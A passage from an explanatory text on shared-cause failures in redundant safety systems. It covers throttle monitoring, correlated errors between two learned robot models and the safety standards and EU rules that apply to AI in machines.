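Simple arithmetic shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose a machine has two separate channels, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects both. With $p$ for the chance that one channel fails and $\beta$ for the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is roughly

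$$P \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The first term is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and the second is less than a millionth. Both channels now fail together about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often as before. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices a failed channel immediately. If a backup fails silently and engineers test it only every 100 hours, it will not work about 5% of the time, and the main channel will fail without a working backup roughly once in 20,000 hours. EGAS therefore requires a test of the shutoff path on every drive.

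Mauser and Thurner list shared causes that could still produce a runaway in a throttle. The pedal may break and move both sensors, the same software error may occur in both processors, or the reference voltage that the computer uses to measure the signals may be faulty. If this reference drops undetected from 5 V to 4 V, every reading comes out 25% too high, so the Camry's 1.6 V and 2.4 V become 2.0 V and 3.0 V. The 1.0 V difference is within the permitted range, so the computer accepts a pedal position that is too far down.

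Mauser and Thurner recommend diversity, which means obtaining the second value in a different way. For example, an air-flow sensor can reveal a wrong throttle position because opening the throttle lets more air into the engine. Similarly, the wheel-slip stop in the Cruise crash worked because it didn't rely on the lidar tracking that had given the wrong position for the pedestrian.

A second learned model may be a less independent check than it appears. Developers often train different models on the same recordings and build them on the same pretrained image networks, so the models' training data tends to lack examples of the same situations. In the real-arm tests described earlier, π0.5 and LaWAM, two different kinds of model, both failed every pick-and-place attempt without the external camera.

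Models can fail together even without any direct link between them, simply because some situations are hard for both. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a model fails in a particular situation, and suppose it is the same for two models whose errors are otherwise independent. Averaged over all situations, the chance that both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

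The first term is the joint failure rate an engineer would expect from multiplying the two average failure rates. The second is the variance of $\theta$, which grows with the differences in difficulty between situations. Suppose the camera is blacked out in 1% of jobs, when both models always fail, and each model fails independently in 1% of the other jobs. Each model then fails in about 2% of all jobs, so multiplying gives about one joint failure in 2,500 jobs, but the true rate is about one in 99.

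To detect this, engineers would have to test both models on the same situations, including many they expect to be difficult, and count how often both fail together, because each model's average success rate would not reveal it. A touch sensor or a joint-torque reading would probably be a better second channel than another camera model, because it would still work if the camera blacked out.

### What the rules require of the model and its checker

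*Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013) classes EGAS, which isn't a law, as a recommendation alongside ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars. ISO 26262 deals with faults, where a part doesn't work as specified. It therefore suits a throttle better than it suits a learned model, which can run exactly as built and still give a wrong reading of the road.

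ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses this gap for AI in road vehicles. It covers inadequate model outputs as well as faults, and extends the safety work to training data, testing and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard, and it isn't binding by itself.

For other machines, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from conventional safety functions that supervise AI-controlled equipment. Simplex and the lunar rover use the second arrangement. A technical report contains no requirements, and the two organisations have since worked on a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

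The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is binding and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Makers may dispute whether this wording covers a model that stops learning before the machine goes on sale. The requirement applies only where machine learning performs the safety function, so a factory arm with a learned policy and a conventional light curtain would appear to fall outside it. An arm that relied on a learned person detector to stop might be covered. The regulation also requires machines designed to work with some autonomy to have a control system that keeps them within their defined task and movement space.
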